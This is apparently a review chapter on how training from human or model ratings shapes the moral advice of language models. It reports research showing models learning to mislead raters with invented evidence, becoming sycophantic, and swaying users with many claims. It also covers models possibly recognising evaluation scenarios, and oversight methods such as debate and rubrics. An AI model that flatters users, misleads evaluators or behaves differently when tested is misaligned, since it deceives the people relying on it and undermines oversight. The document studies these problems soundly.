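A simpler way to use ratings is to have the model write several answers and keep the one with the highest rating. Suppose it writes 16 answers to the woman's question, and each answer's rating is Q + S. Q is the answer's moral quality, and S is appeal unrelated to quality, such as a smooth style. Q and S are independent, each follows a bell curve with an average of zero, and Q has a variance of 1.

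If ratings depended on quality alone, the best-rated of 16 answers would on average be 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one. When appeal also counts, the gain is smaller:

Average gain in Q = 1.77 × covariance of Q and the rating ÷ standard deviation of the rating

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is 1, because S is independent of Q. If S also has a variance of 1, the rating has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so Q and S each rise by 1.77 ÷ 1.41, or 1.25. If S has a variance of 4 instead, the rating's standard deviation is about 2.24, and Q rises by only 0.79 while S rises by 3.16.

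The selected answer is still better than average in both cases. But when S has a variance of 4, the answer looks 3.95 points better than average, and only a fifth of that improvement is real.

The problem is worse when appeal and quality conflict. Suppose the woman would rather keep quiet, and the evidence for the affair is strong. The better answers tell her that her friend deserves to know, while the more comforting ones tell her it is none of her business. If Q and S have a correlation of −0.8 and S again has a variance of 4, the covariance of Q and the rating is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so picking the best-rated answer lowers quality.

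| Appeal (S) | Change in quality | Change in appeal | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1, independent of quality | +1.25 | +1.25 | +2.50 |
| Variance 4, independent of quality | +0.79 | +3.16 | +3.95 |
| Variance 4, correlation of −0.8 with quality | −0.79 | +3.16 | +2.37 |

A developer who looked only at the last column would see an improvement every time. But the conflict has to be quite strong to make quality fall. When S has a variance of 4, the correlation has to be below −0.5, and a milder conflict only slows the improvement in quality.

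Nobody knows how often moral questions involve such a conflict, because Q can't be measured directly. Whether a conflict arises probably depends on the question. Someone who blames themselves for an accident they couldn't have prevented may need comfort, so the kindest answer may also be the best one. That is less likely when someone wants permission to break a promise.

In the example, comparing more answers strengthens the effect and never reverses it, but Shapira and colleagues show that this isn't always true. They prove that selecting the best of N answers changes the average of any trait by N times the covariance between that trait and U^(N−1), where U is the share of possible answers that score no higher. When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so only those matter. If flattering answers usually score badly but a few score extremely well,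 picking the better of two answers could reduce flattery while picking the best of a hundred increases it.

### Approval without correctness

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether training on ratings produces convincing mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used programming problems and questions about long stories. They trained small models to score well on a stand-in for human judgment, then asked people to decide whether the models' answers were correct. People had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

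| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from users' general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were hardly more often correct. On the reading questions, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and argued for them more consistently. Evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so laziness doesn't explain the higher approval.

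The experiment became a standard example of the danger, but it had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model for the reading task never saw the story. The language model saw only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward arguments that sounded plausible.

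Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the stories accounted for most of the gain. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their result shows that this kind of training can make answers more accurate, but not whether the remaining wrong answers became easier or harder to spot.

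Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the limited information as part of a realistic evaluation. That defense is hard to accept for reading questions, because a developer could supply the story. With moral advice, some information is always missing, since a rater has only the woman's account. The reward model is given her message, so moral training is not as hopeless as judging answers about an unseen story. But a plausible argument is more likely to pass for a correct one than it is in a task with an answer key.

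### Rewarding good moral arguments

The closest test with moral questions used a model instead of people as the judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) wanted to improve a small model's moral judgment by rewarding it for arguing well. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that each forced a choice between two duties.

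The model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments at a time from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then compared them in pairs and chose the better-argued one in each, and training rewarded the winners. To check these judgments, the researchers had the model compare 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. It gave inconsistent answers or declared a tie on a third of the pairs, but on the rest its choice matched people's ratings 78.5% of the time.

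| What the model did in separate tests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous case when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with whoever told the story, whichever side that was | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

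The model became more decisive, but its moral judgment did not improve. It wrote "because" and "even if" less often and "must" and "should" much more often, and the judge rewarded these words of obligation more than any other feature the researchers measured. If the woman asked the trained model about her friend, she would probably get a firmer answer than before but have no better reason to rely on it.

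The drop on the fables is only three points, and choosing a fable's moral is very different from advising someone. The judge was also weak. Its overall preferences matched its assessments of rhetoric more closely than its assessments of logic, while a larger version of the model did the opposite. A better judge might therefore have produced better results. No people rated the trained model's arguments, so the experiment can't show that its mistakes became more persuasive to people.

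### Whether ratings make models sycophantic

Sycophancy is the most familiar case where a reply's appeal could conflict with its quality. Many researchers attribute it to human ratings, and some direct evidence shows that ratings reward it. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

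*ELEPHANT* (2025) compares the preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of ratings. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters may have wanted a kinder tone more than agreement.

#### When people prefer validation

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to assess whether the user's claim deserved agreement and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The measure was the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating than the other, minus the share in which it was less validating.

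| Collection of ratings | Who chose | All claims | Mistaken moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users comparing answers to their own questions | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers in the role of the user | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and in many pairs the two answers were equally validating. But the preference is strong in the Chatbot Arena pairs involving mistaken moral claims. If half of those pairs were ties, the more validating answer would have won in about 37% of those pairs and lost in about 13%.

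Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, partly because they share the misconception in the question. The figures for mistaken moral claims fit this idea, although the overall preference was strongest in HH-RLHF. The collections contain different questions and answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who does the rating. A language model decided which moral claims were mistaken, and that decision is itself a moral judgment.

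#### What happens before preference training

Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy, even if they reward it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then on example answers, and then on preferences. The table shows the models' average sycophancy scores on social and personal questions, including disputes in which others had judged the user to be in the wrong.

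| Model | After predicting text | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

The large increase came from the example answers. Preference training raised the score for only one of the three models. Across all the benchmarks, which also covered facts and opinions, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

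This weakens the claim that models flatter people because people like flattery, but ratings may still be partly responsible. Developers often take example answers from existing chatbots, which may have learned their style from earlier ratings. The three models also learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the separate reward model usually used, and they are much smaller than the leading chatbots.

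Different kinds of sycophancy may also have different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual multiple-choice questions. Models already gave weight to a claim in the user's question before they had any training as assistants. They did not commonly abandon a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" until later. This behavior was already present after training on example answers, and preference training then reduced it in one family of models and increased it in another.

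This second kind matters more when a user argues with a chatbot about its advice. But a chatbot can check a factual answer against what it has learned, and it may respond differently when the user objects that it has misjudged a friendship.

#### When a model does the rating

Replacing the raters with a model may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using a judge that followed instructions for either a value or its opposite.

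After training for the 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% after training for their opposites. The researchers had picked values that were likely to have this effect, and randomly picked values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, so the three-point difference does not estimate the effect in real products. It shows that training on a well-meant principle can reward the same flattery that developers hoped to avoid by writing principles.

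### Moral positions under pressure

A model's tendency to give in to pressure is worse if it gives in regardless of whether the other side is right. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) describes tests in which nine models faced social pressure towards or away from the answer that a benchmark counted as correct. On factual questions, they gave in to 40.2% of the helpful pressure and 31.8% of the misleading pressure. On moral questions, they gave in to both at nearly the same rate, 36.8% for helpful pressure and 37.1% for misleading pressure.

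More capable models were better at telling helpful pressure from misleading pressure on factual questions, but not on moral ones. This suggests that general progress in AI won't solve the problem by itself. But the moral result depends on accepting the benchmark's answers, which is easier for a plain case of theft than for the friend's affair.

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) measured how far arguments moved eight models from their starting positions on 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models answered on a seven-point scale, and the method didn't require knowing the correct answers. When an argument supported a position one or two points away, the models typically moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. When the position was at least four points away, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way, so they weren't simply agreeing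 with whatever they were told.

The supposed source of a view also affected whether models adopted it. GPT-4o switched to a position it had not originally preferred in 91% of cases when told the position was its own earlier answer, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's. Newer models were much less affected by the source, though most still gave more weight to views presented as their own.

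In another test, a model discussed a dilemma with three other copies of itself. The more capable models generally held their position as long as one copy supported them, and some gave way only when all three disagreed. The two weakest models became less confident with each additional copy that disagreed.

A model can resist pressure and still reason badly. A distant view may be correct, and the number of copies that hold it is poor evidence either way. Wang and Koch point out that closeness, ownership and headcount influence people too, and suggest that models learned these habits from human writing. They compared only finished models, so their results cannot show what ratings contributed. A small comparison with 17 factual questions found no similar effect of distance, so findings about factual sycophancy may not apply to moral questions.

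### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) shows more directly what happens when developers aim for agreement. Its large experiments varied the model, its instructions, its training and how far it tailored its arguments to the person. The average version moved people's political views by 9.4 percentage points. The most persuasive combination would move them by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

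That combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate, which is six or seven false claims per conversation. But the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that more inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive. A model pushed to give a lot of evidence may just make more mistakes.

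*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports the idea that making more claims is more persuasive. AI normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted how much it could write, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the human experts. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People may have been impressed by the number of arguments, or a longer list may have been more likely to include one that suited them. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

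Neither set of experiments measured the quality of moral reasoning, so only part of the result carries over. Advice about the affair contains few claims that anyone could look up. But a chatbot could give the woman eight reasons for keeping quiet, and she might find them more convincing than two stronger ones. If raters respond the same way, a reward model will learn to favour long lists of considerations. Fact-checking wouldn't catch this, because an answer can weigh considerations badly even if every sentence in it is true.

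### Ratings can also improve moral answers

These problems can make training on ratings look worse than it is. Before such training, a model might answer the woman with a joke, a change of subject or a plan for revenge. Raters are good at rejecting answers this bad, so training on their choices makes such answers rarer. In these cases, the better answers are also the more appealing ones. Even in the worked example, selection improved quality whenever appeal and quality were independent.

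Research on questions with known answers supports this defence. On the 60% to 70% of questions where Shapira and colleagues' reward models did not favour agreement, picking the highest-scoring reply made the model less likely to endorse the user's mistake. Chandna and colleagues found that models were much more accurate once they had the information they needed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people often preferred validation where the user deserved it, which a good adviser should provide.

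Evidence that preference training improves moral answers is hard to interpret. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scores models on a scale based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which rank the kinds of reasons people give. A model specialised for programming, which had received less preference training on moral matters, used fewer moral terms and scored lower than general-purpose models. The training may have improved the general-purpose models' moral reasoning, or only taught them to use language that scores well. The researchers favour the second explanation, but concede that the highest stages closely resemble what preference training aims for, so their argument may be circular.

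Ratings may also become less useful as models improve. When some answers are terrible and others are good, quality strongly affects which answer people choose. Once training has removed the terrible answers, the rest differ less in quality but can still differ just as much in appeal, so the same raters, choosing in the same way, could end up selecting mainly for appeal. Suppose the variance of quality (Q) in the worked example falls from 1 to 0.25 while the variance of appeal (S) stays at 1. Picking the best-rated of 16 answers then raises quality by only 0.39, down from 1.25, and raises appeal by 1.58.

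## Ways to oversee moral judgment without relying on lay preference alone

Once training has removed a model's terrible answers, people's preferences between two decent ones may reflect appeal more than quality. One remedy is to find better judges. Another is to ask ordinary judges easier questions, such as whether a detail in a case matters or whether a reply meets an objection.

Every design still needs human moral judgment, because somebody has to choose the experts, decide which details are irrelevant, or write the principles. The designs differ in how hard that judgment is and in whether people can make it before a well-written answer influences them.

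### Expert raters and rubrics

Asking an ethicist which of two finished answers is better, as developers ask lay raters, wastes much of the ethicist's advantage. Ethicists may like fluent prose too, and in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order and wording of scenarios swayed philosophers about as much as other academics.

It is probably better to have an ethicist write a rubric before anyone reads an answer. If the ethicist has already written that good advice about the affair must consider how sure the woman is of what she saw, they will notice when an elegant answer leaves that out. Marking answers against the rubric is easier than ranking them, but it still takes judgment, since an answer can mention the woman's uncertainty briefly and then ignore it.

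*MoReBench* showed that experts can write rubrics for a thousand dilemmas. Studies in which experts judge answers directly tend to be much smaller. The Wharton panel had 18 members, 17 of whom responded. In one of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, a medical-ethics panel judged GPT-4 on eight cases. A more useful experiment would train one model on expert rubrics and another on lay preferences, then have a separate group of ethicists look for serious omissions in both models' advice.

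#### When the experts disagree

Suppose one ethicist thinks friends owe each other the truth, while another thinks nobody should interfere in a relationship because of one sighting. Averaging their scores would favour an answer such as "you should probably tell her", which neither believes. But both might agree that the woman should separate what she saw from what she inferred, and should not threaten the partner.

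A rubric limited to such shared points would catch many bad answers without requiring the developer to take sides. But the developer couldn't use it to decide how much the friend's right to know should count against the chance of a mistake. This is a serious gap because models' competence is least established in weighing considerations, so the developer most needs the experts' help with the judgments they are likely to disagree about most.

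Snoswell and colleagues suggest that developers ask whether a model is reasonable, as people ask of one another, instead of looking for the correct verdict. A reasonable adviser avoids verdicts that no sensible person would hold, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. The two ethicists could each accept the other's advice as reasonable while still disagreeing with it. Only 10 of the 69 papers assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, whereas 52 compared them with a reference answer.

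They also recommend breaking a moral argument into steps and comparing the model with human experts at each one. Experts who disagree about the conclusion may still agree that something is missing from the argument. But a panel can share a blind spot as easily as a crowd can, and whoever picks the panel still faces the credentials problem. Publishing the points on which the experts disagreed would at least let outsiders see which disputes the developer had settled for them.

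### Changing only what should not matter

In a consistency test, people get two versions of the same case and the model's verdict on each. They only have to decide whether the difference between the versions matters morally, not which verdict is right. In the table, the first two messages are such a pair, and the third is a check on that pair.

| The woman's message | Difference from the first message | What a sound adviser would do |
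|---|---|---|
| "On Tuesday I saw my friend's partner kissing another woman. Should I tell my friend?" | None | Give some verdict |
| "On Thursday I saw my friend's partner kissing another woman. Should I tell my friend?" | Irrelevant | Give the same verdict |
| "A colleague heard that my friend's partner kissed another woman. Should I tell my friend?" | Relevant | Be more cautious |

If a model's advice is "tell her" about Tuesday and "keep quiet" about Thursday, something other than the facts of the case has affected it. But a model whose advice is always "keep quiet" passes this test. The third message helps to expose that model, because its advice doesn't change when the evidence gets weaker. A model could pass all three checks and still give the friend's interests far too little weight.

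Delphi, an early system trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, failed to treat equivalent acts alike. Schuster and Kilov report that it rated torturing a cat in secret as "cruel" but doing so "if others don't see it" as "okay".

People seem to be good at the judgment this method requires. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two reviewers checked 100 edited dilemmas, and both thought every edit had preserved the central conflict. Two raters would be very unlikely to agree so completely on the best advice for 100 people.

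#### How often verdicts change

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models to say who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model explained itself before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
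| The same instructions appeared in a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |

The models also gave inconsistent judgments on about 8% of the disputes when nothing had been changed, so the 7.5% is not evidence of a problem with trivial details. Consistency tests need this kind of baseline to distinguish sensitivity to the edit from ordinary randomness.

The result for point of view is harder to judge. A sensible listener might trust a narrator's account of a quarrel more than a participant's, so part of the 24.3% could be reasonable. Moving the instructions gives no comparable reason to change a judgment.

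The researchers' instructions mattered even more. When they gave a model only the story, without asking it to assign blame, it blamed the narrator in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% under the standard instructions. It mostly offered support and practical suggestions instead. Users usually just describe their problem, so a developer who tests a model by asking for verdicts may approve behaviour that users will rarely see.

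#### A more favourable test

Newer models did better in a test of whether they still notice the same moral considerations in a case after distractions are added. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 short moral cases and added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the morally relevant features of each version. A separate program measured how similar the lists were in meaning.

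The models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the models' lists stayed relevant to the case despite the distractions. A much smaller and weaker model scored about the same as unrelated cases, which shows that the measure can detect a failure.

But the measure averages over the whole list, so a model could easily score well while omitting one crucial feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of the story about Ethan and the cat, including that the children may be neglected. After some distracting details are added, it finds the other nine features again, each with a similarity of 0.90, but misses the possible neglect, for which the closest match on its new list scores 0.60. The average is (9 × 0.90 + 0.60) ÷ 10 = 0.87, which is higher than any of the eight models scored, even though the model missed the most important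 fact.

Another limitation, the researchers point out, is that a model could score perfectly by giving the same generic list every time. They regard stability as necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity.

A model may also pass because it recognises the test. Libert and colleagues adapted an insider-trading scenario from published research, and some models never broke the rules, however the researchers worded it. These models may firmly object to insider trading, or they may have learned to refuse this well-known scenario. The results fit both explanations, so developers need to keep writing new cases.

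### Debate and critique

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems make the strongest case for opposite answers while a person judges which is right. The proposal depends on the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes how this could make a difficult judgment manageable. Each debater attacks a flaw in the other's argument, then a flaw in the defence of that point, until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to settle. If two models argued about whether the woman should tell her friend, they might narrow the dispute to whether a kiss seen from across the street could have been a greeting, which most people could judge. But they might instead narrow it to whether loyalty to a friend outweighs a couple's privacy, a shorter question than the original but no easier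 to judge.

#### Experiments with known answers

The best-known debate experiments used questions about long stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered 88% of questions correctly after reading a debate between models and 60% without help.

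These debates gave the judges information they lacked, because the debaters could quote the story. In a debate about the affair, the judge and both models have the woman's message, so there is no hidden text to quote. Debate has had mixed results without this advantage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges and found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

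Debate can still help people who start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consulting a single adviser, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. But researchers could check these claims, and it is an open question whether debate also helps with other kinds.

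The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had 507 participants and covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after |
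|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% after the debate, 62.2% after the discussion |

The improvement in the first row is statistically reliable, but the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did afterward, which is not reliably better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. The third row makes the benefit of debate more believable, although that improvement wasn't statistically reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

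Combining several people's judgments helped more than having them talk. The researchers simulated group votes using answers that individuals had already given. With more weight on confident people's answers, the groups would have gone from 45.8% correct before the debate to 65.3% after it. This fits the Condorcet theorem, but on a moral question a group may share a mistake and be confident about it.

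Language models were less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters for using debate in training, because people could never read enough debates and developers would want models to judge them instead.

#### Debates about moral questions

None of those experiments involved moral questions. An earlier paper by much the same team, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), tested debate on 145 matters of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, but the judge was a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The four debating models had taken stable positions on each question.

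The judge tended to favour the same side of a question regardless of who argued for it, choosing that side in 78% to 86% of repeated trials. It may have been following its own opinion, or that side may have been better. The experiment cannot show which, because the questions have no answer key.

When the debaters took turns, the judge usually favoured whoever spoke second. When the researchers described the judge's supposed opinions, debaters often chose to defend a position that matched those opinions instead of the one they had taken earlier. Developers can avoid both problems by assigning the sides and having the models write their arguments at the same time.

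A problem that is harder to solve is that judging individual arguments could favour a different side from judging the whole debate. The debaters won more often when they defended positions they had taken before the debate. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's earlier position as clearer and more relevant.

#### Answering objections

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert object that researchers can validate debate only where they already know the answer. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), they ask instead how well a model can defend whatever verdict it reaches.

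Their method begins by identifying the kind of argument the model has used. If the model tells the woman to speak up because her friend will suffer more later, that is an argument from consequences. Each kind of argument has standard critical questions, which here might include how likely the suffering is and whether speaking up could cause worse harm. The model answers them, and judges score whether its claims are believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

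The researchers tried this on nine models and 200 ambiguous dilemmas. The models generally defended their answers well. Their most common failure was giving too little support for a conclusion, but the method also caught contradictions and false premises. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model whose reasoning the researchers could examine used a different kind of argument in its answer than in its reasoning. In those cases, a person who questioned only the answer would be testing reasons that may not have led to the verdict.

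Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were among the models tested, did the scoring. People stepped in only when the two models disagreed about whether a defence had failed. Whether ordinary readers could do the scoring is untested, but they would probably find it easier to decide whether a reply answers a specific objection than to decide which advice is better.

A skilled advocate can defend a bad position, and giving up a position under questioning is sometimes right. The researchers therefore recorded whether a model changed its position but did not count a change as a failure.

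*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes replacing debate between models with cooperation. Two models look for the point on which their disagreement depends, each can adopt the other's view, and a person checks the result. This could spare people from judging between two sophisticated arguments. On a moral question, however, it may also remove the most useful part of a debate, a determined case for the other side. Models with similar training could share a mistake, and the person would see only a well-reasoned consensus.

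### Written principles

People who write principles must decide which values should guide a model and which take priority, and later whether its behaviour fits what they wrote. They don't have to choose between finished answers.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic mainly explains values to Claude and trusts it to apply them, but also sets a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also drops much of the earlier detail about style, because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

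This makes sense for questions like the woman's, since no list of rules could anticipate them all. But it also gives some of the judgment back to the model. Anyone can check whether an answer broke a rule against calling an absent person a liar, but it is much harder to check whether it showed care. The values can also conflict, so two models could follow the same document and give opposite advice. Respect for the woman's agency favours leaving the decision to her, while minimising harm might favour urging her to speak if her friend's health is at risk.

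Sycophancy fell after Anthropic's training on relationship advice, which is some evidence that principles work. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a well-meant principle can itself reward flattery, so developers have to test a principle's effects in practice as well as consider whether it sounds right.

#### Public input

The people who write these documents are mostly company staff, but the public could do some of this work. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on principles drawn from Anthropic's 2023 public vote with one trained on principles written by the company. The publicly guided model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and was about equally good at language and mathematics. Public input therefore need not make a model less capable, but the researchers did not measure whether it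 led to better moral advice.

Participants voted on general statements, and people can agree that a chatbot should be honest while disagreeing about what honesty requires when a friend's partner is having an affair. Researchers could show participants how the trained model applied each principle to a dozen cases and then let them vote again. This would partly answer Schuster and Kilov's objection that voters cannot foresee how a trained model will apply their principles. To keep good writing from swaying the second vote, the researchers could show only the model's recommendations and main reasons, in plain notes.

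### Procedures for the person taking the advice

The woman can't inspect a model's training, and no panel will check the particular answer she gets, so oversight methods meant to help her have to change how she uses the advice.

#### Writing down a view first

A person who wants a chatbot's advice on a moral decision could first write down what she intends to do, how sure she is and what would change her mind. She would still have to judge the advice herself, but she could compare it with what she wrote. If the chatbot agreed with her and added no new reason, she could see that she had gained only reassurance.

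The best evidence for this comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people chose ingredient substitutions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, and others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these procedures reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose its design by user preference might well reject the safer one.

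Committing to a view can also make people stubborn. Participants in the lottery experiment stated an amount before talking to an adviser, and most then gave close to that amount. That is good if their first view was sound, but it could also mean they dismissed something important the adviser had noticed.

#### Questions and several perspectives

Some philosophers and designers think a chatbot should help people reason instead of giving them verdicts. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (Liew, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal chatbot as a facilitator that encourages people to challenge their assumptions. Such a chatbot might ask the woman exactly what she saw, or what she would want if she were the friend. She would then have to supply the reasons and reach the conclusion herself, which would give her the practice that Vallor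 fears people may lose.

Liew and colleagues surveyed 758 people who imagined asking a chatbot for moral advice. Those who thought the chatbot more likeable or intelligent also tended to think it more capable of moral judgment. The study did not test a chatbot that only asks questions, but if a pleasant manner contributes to that impression, such a chatbot could gain moral authority too. Its questions can also steer people toward a particular answer. For example, "How will she feel when she learns that you knew?" clearly implies that the person should tell her.

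A chatbot could instead present arguments for telling the friend, for waiting and for saying nothing. The woman would be less likely to miss an alternative, and she would still weigh the options herself. But the model would still choose which options to include and how well to argue for each. Giving each option equal space could also make a weak one seem stronger than it is. In the classroom experiment by Jin and colleagues, a model that questioned students' views did not reliably lead them to give more reasons, so disagreement alone may not be enough to make people think harder.

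#### When to reveal the source

Disclosure means telling people that a machine wrote the advice and letting them decide how much that should matter. Its effects are modest. In several of the experiments on dilemmas, lying and quarrels, people who knew the advice came from AI were influenced about as much as people who did not.

Meincke and colleagues raise a different concern, that disclosing an AI's authorship early may put people off good advice. They suggest that organisations could present an AI's recommendation alongside a human expert's and let people consider the arguments before learning who wrote which, so that they have to judge the arguments on their merits. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this raises difficult questions about manipulation.

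The objection is strongest if the purpose is to get more people to accept the AI's advice. People may have good reasons for wanting a human adviser, such as being able to hold that person responsible for the advice. Hiding the source until they like the argument bypasses those reasons without answering them. Revealing the source afterwards may not undo the effect, because they will already have formed an opinion.

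Hiding a source needn't be manipulative if people know it is hidden and why. Examiners often mark papers without seeing the names, and nobody feels tricked. The same could be true here if people agreed to a blind comparison, knew that one of the advisers was a machine, and learned which one before making their decision. They could then say whether the information had changed their minds. Since hiding the source changed people's choices only modestly in the Wharton experiment, an organisation would lose little by being open about the procedure.

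The European Union's AI Act would also restrict secrecy in live conversations, because it requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI by the first interaction, unless this is obvious.

#### The European rule on over-reliance

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Those people must also be able to disregard or override the output.

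High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses who qualifies for public benefits. An ordinary chatbot that advises someone about a friend is not on the list, so Article 14 would not protect the woman, though it would protect a job applicant ranked by a model. The article also requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the danger, and awareness may not be enough. Most participants in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues thought that ChatGPT's advice had not affected their moral judgment, but for many of them it probably had.

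When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, this rule was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The starting date depends on the outcome of that proposal.

### Comparing the designs

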